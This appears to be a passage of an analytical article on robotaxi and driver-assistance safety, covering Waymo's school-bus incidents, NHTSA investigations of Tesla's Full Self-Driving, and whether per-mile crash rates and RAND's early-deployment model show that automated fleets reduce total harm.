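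Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars are safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but checking it would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers commit violations when they encounter a stopped school bus, which crashes per mile don't measure.

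### Emergency scenes and sudden stops

In April 2026, five Waymos blocked emergency crews at the scene of a shooting. If a blocked road delays an ambulance and a patient gets worse, no crash database records the harm. A police officer can shout at a human driver to move, but a driverless car may need help from remote staff or the emergency crew.

Crash data capture sudden stops better, since Waymo points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. Both Waymo's figures and police records leave out crashes that a car provokes without being touched. This omission favors Waymo only if its cars provoke such crashes more often than human drivers do.

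Some alarming behavior is also only a minor hazard. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Defect investigations

These are the main recent investigations of Waymo and Tesla vehicles.

| Subject | Vehicles | Opened | Latest step |
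|---|---|---|---|
| Waymos passing school buses | 2,895 | October 2025 | Second inquiry opened in November 2026 |
| Waymo hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, California | One crash | January 2026 | NTSB, in a parallel investigation, published preliminary findings by March 2026 |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in glare and poor visibility | 3.2 million | October 2024 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026 |
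| FSD running red lights and entering wrong lanes | 2.9 million | October 2025 | Tesla had until April 2026 to supply some data |
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | October 2026 | NHTSA is reviewing a petition to investigate |
| Unexpected braking in Teslas | 695,000 | 2022 | Closed in July 2026 |

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) covers the NTSB's work on both Waymo cases. The school-zone petition is based on a few videos and reports no crashes, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

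The visibility investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies entirely on cameras, so Tesla added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades their view and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD gave no warning until immediately before impact. In several, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million.

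Even if all nine of these crashes were among the 830 major collisions that Tesla counted with the system on, eliminating them would lower FSD's average collision rate by only about 1%. That average doesn't show how FSD behaves in low sun, which a driver heading into low sun needs to know.

The investigation of traffic violations began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD had entered an intersection against a red light. Some of the cars had first stopped completely, which would have reassured a supervising driver. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. The number of incidents later rose above 80, according to EVMagz.

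NHTSA moved Tesla's deadline for submitting data from January 19 to February 23 and then to March 9 (Electrek, 2026), and later extended the deadline for part of the data to April 13 (NHTSA, 2026). Investigators don't always attribute crashes to the software, though. In July the NTSB confirmed that a driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026).

### One error in thousands of cars

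Several of the red-light incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Human drivers run red lights there too, but for different reasons from one another, whereas cars with the same software make the same mistakes.

Suppose 3,000 cars each encounter an unusual traffic signal once. If human drivers each have a 1% chance of misreading it, about 30 will, and the number will almost always fall between 15 and 45. If the cars all run one program, and there is a 1% chance that the program misreads the signal, the expected number is still 30, but the actual number will be either 0 or 3,000.

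Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can correct every car overnight, whereas a ticket corrects at most one human driver. How much that helps depends on how general the correction is. NHTSA understood that Tesla had dealt with the problem at Joppa, but that doesn't show that FSD reads signals correctly at other intersections. An update can also spread a new fault to the whole fleet.

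### Does a good average excuse a dangerous fault?

Koopman argues that safety involves more than net crash rates. A vehicle with an acceptable overall record can still need a recall if a particular malfunction creates an unreasonable risk, and Tesla has had to recall FSD for dangerous driving behavior. Regulators treat ordinary cars the same way, so a model that rarely crashes still needs a recall if its brakes sometimes fail.

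Averages also don't show who bears the risk. A robotaxi fleet could prevent many injuries to adults in cars while causing a few more to children getting off buses, and total injuries would still fall. Those children's parents could reasonably object, especially if the company knew what was causing the injuries and could have fixed it.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a car is ready, rather than relying on the average crash rate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

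The usual reply is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark, and they drive about 17 million miles a month. If regulators grounded the fleet for a month and people drove all of those miles instead, there would be about 53 more injury crashes.

This is a strong argument against grounding the whole fleet, but a weak one against a narrow restriction. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. If the restriction had removed 5% of the roughly 406,000 miles a week that Waymo was driving there in the spring of 2026, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about two extra injury crashes over a 36-week school year. That increase is small enough to accept in order to remove a known danger to children while engineers work on it.

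### RAND's case for early deployment

The RAND Corporation modelled whether to allow automated cars on the road when they are only slightly safer than human drivers or wait years for much safer ones. It found that deploying earlier prevents more harm, a result Waymo cites.

In a simple version of the model, human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on a set of trips. Cars that are 10% safer are ready now, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Deploying now saves 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the decade. After that, deploying now and waiting each save 900 a year. The advantage of deploying early rests on the assumption that the first cars are already safer than the drivers they replace.

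Nobody could verify that assumption for deaths at launch, since even a 20% improvement takes billions of miles of driving to show. If the first cars were 10% more dangerous, starting early would cause 1,000 more deaths over the decade.

The model's result also depends on how early crashes affect later progress. If they caused a backlash that kept the 90% safer cars off the road for two extra years, the delay would lead to 1,800 additional deaths, more than the early start had prevented. If experience on the road brought those cars forward by two years, it would save another 1,600 lives. A backlash seems more likely after crashes that look inexcusable, so fixing specific faults quickly supports the case for early deployment.

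Waymo's situation is better than the one in this example. Its cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the benefit of deploying them now doesn't depend on a difference too small to measure. Their effect on deaths is still uncertain.

### Do fewer crashes per mile mean fewer crashes?

A lower crash rate per mile means fewer crashes in total unless the fleet drives many more miles than it replaces. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes per mile would have to drive five miles for every human mile it replaced to have as many crashes as the human drivers would have had.

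Waymo's own threshold, a rise of more than 80% in total driving, does not account for how much human driving the fleet replaces. Suppose that for every 100 miles people used to drive, the fleet takes over R miles and drives 5R miles to do so. Total driving rises by 4R miles, but the number of crashes stays the same if the fleet crashes one-fifth as often per mile as people do.

| Share of human driving replaced | Rise in total driving that cancels the benefit |
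|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 200% |
| 100% | 400% |

Waymo's figure is therefore right only if its fleet replaces 20% of human driving. The fleet currently accounts for less than 0.01% of American miles. If all those miles were additional, total driving would rise by less than 0.01%, far below Waymo's threshold, but crashes would still increase.

Waymo doesn't publish how many miles its cars drive for each human mile they replace. It describes its service as comparable to human ride-hailing, though, and there is some evidence on how much driving ride-hailing adds. Alejandro Henao drove for Uber and Lyft in Denver and surveyed his passengers. He and Wesley Marshall estimated that ride-hailing led to about 84% more vehicle miles than there would have been without it. Some riders would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and drivers covered about 41% of their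 miles with no passenger.

At the Denver ratio, a fleet drives 1.84 miles for each mile it replaces. A fleet with Waymo's 82% lower injury crash rate would then have about 67% fewer injury crashes than the driving it replaced. Waymo's cars are empty for about half of their miles in California, so its ratio could be higher, but even at three miles for each one replaced, the reduction would be 46%. A fleet with a crash rate 20% lower per mile would have 47% more crashes than the driving it replaced at the Denver ratio.

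Waymo also cites studies in which shared automated vehicles greatly reduce total driving. These studies describe what such fleets could achieve, and Waymo reports no measured drop in driving in the cities it serves.
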